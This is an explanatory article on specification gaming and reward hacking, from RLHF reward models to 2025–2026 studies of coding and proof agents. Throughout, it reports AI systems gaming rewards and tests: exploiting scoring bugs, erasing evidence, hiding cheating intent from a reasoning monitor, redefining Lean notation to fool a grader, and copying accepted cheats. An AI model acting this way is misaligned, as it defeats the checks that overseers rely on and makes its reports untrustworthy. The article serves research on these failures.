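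For tasks such as mathematics, developers increasingly use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the reward depends on whether an answer passes a check. Lambert describes this as one of the main areas of innovation in 2026. It brings back written reward functions. A coding model rewarded for passing tests has the same kind of objective as GenProg, the bug-fixing program that deleted the correct answers. Developers therefore still use reward modelling for tasks that are hard to check automatically, but now use written rewards for many of the others.

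Other systems combine the two approaches by scoring answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) reports training a small language model on health questions this way, with another model scoring the answers. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model that writes the rubrics earns more reward when a rubric favours the answer that people preferred. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model that learns to apply rubrics by matching the median scores of several leading AI models.

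## Can a learned reward be gamed as well?

The researchers who taught Hopper its backflip also tried to teach a robot to grasp objects, with people judging its attempts on video. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges estimate depth.

Agents can game a reward model because its predictions are still a proxy for what people want. Sometimes the people giving feedback misjudge what they see. At other times the model wrongly scores unfamiliar behaviour that people would judge correctly. Continued feedback can correct the model's mistakes, but it doesn't help when the behaviour fools the people giving it.

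### When people misjudge the behaviour

The 2023 Rational Animations film that Miles narrated uses the robot hand to argue that human feedback would not end specification gaming, because it is "only a leaky proxy" for what people want. The researchers wanted the robot to grasp a ball, but training rewarded it for making the judges think it had. According to the script, an agent will fool its evaluators if that is easier to learn than the task.

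That is a little too strong, since the agent first has to find the trick by chance, and the judges have to fall for it. The film also says the agent learned to fool people, which could suggest that it meant to, but the agent didn't need to know what a judge is. It tried many movements, and training made the ones that looked like a grasp more common.

In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), the AI safety researcher Scott Emmons discusses a paper he co-wrote on the general problem that human evaluators may see only part of what happens.

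People can also reward the wrong thing even when they see everything. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games using recordings of an expert player and human comparisons between clips. In Pong and Breakout, the person giving feedback cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, a treasure-hunting game in which dying doesn't reduce the score, the person penalised deaths and the agent became passive.

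### When the reward model is wrong

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the feedback at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. It repeated the same movements in very long volleys. A person watching could have seen that neither side was scoring, but people had stopped giving feedback by then.

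In DeepMind's 2017 post, Leike and colleagues explained that an agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to predict the value of situations it has had no feedback on. Some of these predictions will be too high. Suppose 100 strange behaviours are all worth nothing, but the predictions for them are wrong by up to 5 points in either direction. The average prediction is about zero, but training favours the behaviour with the highest prediction, so an agent that tries them all will settle on one with a prediction close to 5.

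Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly. They took reward models from successful training runs, froze them so they couldn't learn any more, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents didn't do significantly better on any of the nine games, even though the reward models had already learned from thousands of comparisons. They did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed.

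*Specification Gaming Examples* reports that the agent in Hero fired shots that barely missed a spider, that the one in Montezuma's Revenge seemed about to grab a key but didn't, and that the one in Private Eye made moves that looked as if they would lead to capturing a suspect. Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward models' predictions matched the real score less closely over short stretches of play than over long ones. An agent could exploit this when a model gave the reward slightly too early.

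An agent can exploit a reward model that can't quite distinguish a hit from a near miss. Suppose the model gives 10 points for shooting the spider and 9 for barely missing. A hit removes the spider, while a miss leaves it there for another shot. The agent gets 10 points for one hit and 90 for ten misses, so it learns to miss.

In most of these experiments, a program that knew the real score compared the clips, so human confusion isn't needed to explain this kind of failure. The list has a similar case from 2019, in which a robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a neural network trained to recognise pictures of the finished task. The robot moved its arm in an odd way that the network classified as a success with complete confidence, although the object wasn't on the marker. The network's training hadn't included that kind of failure.

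### What continued feedback can fix

If people keep comparing clips during training, they will eventually see the endless volley or the near misses and prefer other clips. The reward model then predicts less reward for that behaviour, and the agent has to try something else. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With continued feedback, an agent's real score sometimes fell while its predicted reward rose, but only temporarily. This is good evidence that continued feedback works in Atari games, where a person can usually see from a short clip whether the agent hit the spider.

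It wouldn't have worked for the robot hand, because the judges would have kept approving the fake grasp. The formula from the previous section makes this precise. Suppose people compare a fake grasp with a clumsy real one, and a share q of them prefer the fake. With enough comparisons, the model's predicted probability settles at q. Solving for the gap between the two rewards gives

R(fake) − R(real) = ln(q / (1 − q))

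If 80% of people prefer the fake, the gap is ln(4), or about 1.39 in favour of the fake. Collecting a million comparisons instead of a hundred makes the estimate of this gap much more precise, but the agent still learns the wrong behaviour. The white lines worked because they changed q, the share of people who prefer the fake. If only 20% prefer it once they can judge depth, the gap becomes −1.39 and the real grasp gets the higher reward.

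Random mistakes do less damage than mistakes all in the same direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that people chose the wrong clip in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which made little difference in most games but did considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

Continued feedback also can't prevent a bad behaviour from happening the first time. That hardly matters in Atari, but Leike and colleagues pointed out in their 2018 plan for reward modelling that a physical robot could injure someone and a personal assistant could send a terrible email. They suggested asking people about hypothetical situations in advance, but acknowledged that realistic ones might be very hard to generate. They thought a good enough reward model would in principle solve the problem of gaming, but they described the question of whether anyone could build one in practice as "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

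### Reward models for language

Both problems also arose when developers began using reward models to train language models. In a 2024 comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called these reward models "just a vibe check". They predict which answers people will like, and people may like an answer that is wrong. Karpathy added that developers can't run RLHF for very long, because the language model soon learns to produce answers that game the reward model.

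A tendency to agree with the user is one likely result of gaming a learned reward. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, attributes this tendency to training language models to produce work that human evaluators prefer.

Vaid also describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that resembles the robot hand. They used a monitor to look for plans to cheat in a coding model's written reasoning, and it detected cheating well. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention, which made the cheating harder to detect.

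### Automatic checks as rewards

Automatic checks now supply the reward in much training on code and mathematics, so an answer can't earn it just by impressing a person. But a model may still be able to pass the checks without doing the task, as GenProg did.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reported that models from several developers got impossibly high scores on METR's tests by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the setup. The models could tell that users wouldn't want this, and they rejected cheating when METR asked them about it. METR concluded that the models understood the users' goals but didn't seem to share them.

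Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always stop it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, one Anthropic agent used a loophole after being explicitly told not to. An OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use a particular piece of software, then added code to erase evidence of how it had reached its answer. METR's researchers didn't think this was cause for alarm yet, partly because they doubted the models could hide such behaviour on a large scale.

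A case from September 2026 shows how a model can get around even a strict check. Google DeepMind had 100 agents write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent noticed that the grader blocked only four Lean commands and still allowed "local notation", which lets an author change what a symbol means. This is like proving that 2 + 2 = 5 by first declaring that "5" means four. The text of the theorem stayed the same, so the grader accepted the proof.

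The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The agents had solved 37 problems honestly, and they cleared the remaining 34 in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, more than the 14% that cheated. The whistleblowers checked the fake proofs, warned other agents and filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

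### Does cheating spread?

Vaid studied how cheating spreads between agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

Many of the agents worked in teams and could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. This made a large difference:

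| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so the small differences between them don't mean much. The large ones suggest that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. Some agents said so in their reasoning, with one writing that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". But agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat, which may be why many copied it anyway.

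Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record.

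These agents were released models that no longer changed, so they were not learning from rewards during the experiments. Their cheating was therefore specification gaming but not reward hacking in the strict sense. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test.

Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they influenced each other. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controlled which agents saw a cheat.

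Learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Around the time that its rate of successful cheating passed 2%, its scores rose on all their tests of misalignment. It gave more deceptive answers and became more willing to do harm in scenarios involving blackmail or stolen data. Two publicly released Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misalignment on the same tests, so Anthropic's ordinary training does not inevitably produce this behaviour.

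### Is it really gaming?

Krakovna considers the evidence for specification gaming strong, with more than 70 examples from AI systems and others from human institutions. But in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she cautioned that examples from language models require a judgment call. If a chatbot gives a confident but wrong answer, it may have learned to sound confident because that earns a high reward, or it may lack the information to answer correctly.

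This is less of a problem for the newer studies of coding agents. An agent could pass Vaid's faulty test only by cheating, so one that passed hadn't just made a mistake while trying to solve the problem. METR's models could explain that users wouldn't want what the models had done. This is good evidence that they understood the task, but weaker evidence about why they cheated, since a model's account of its own behaviour can leave out the real causes.

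Ambiguous instructions are another difficulty. If someone tells a model to win a game of chess and it tampers with the board, it has arguably done what they asked. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a 2025 test of five models, included a version of this scenario along with three others. The results varied with the wording of the instructions. But OpenAI's o3, which cheated by far the most, often did so even when told not to, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also had another language model decide what counted as cheating, so individual cases are open to some dispute.

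Vaid told agents not to cheat, but in some experiments also told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that worked alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that second statement. When Vaid removed it from the instructions for teams with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated, so some of the cheating was a response to conflicting instructions.

Clearer messages helped some models more than others. When Vaid added a note saying that the test was faulty, the share of agents that copied an accepted cheat fell from 86% to 44% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. Once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated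 after a warning.

Differences in training may matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. It evidently understood the problem, so its honesty wasn't just a failure to work out how to cheat. But this was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, and how models rank may depend on the task. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

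Anthropic's researchers also found that they could stop cheating from leading to worse behaviour by adding one line to the instructions during training, telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable. They think the model had learned from its original training text to associate cheating with being misaligned, and that the extra line broke this association. A commentator in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) objected that a fix that depends on the wording of a prompt is not a fix. The objection is fair if the method is judged as a cure for cheating, because a model trained this way can still learn to cheat. But the line was meant to limit the consequences of cheating, and developers would still need better checks to prevent it.
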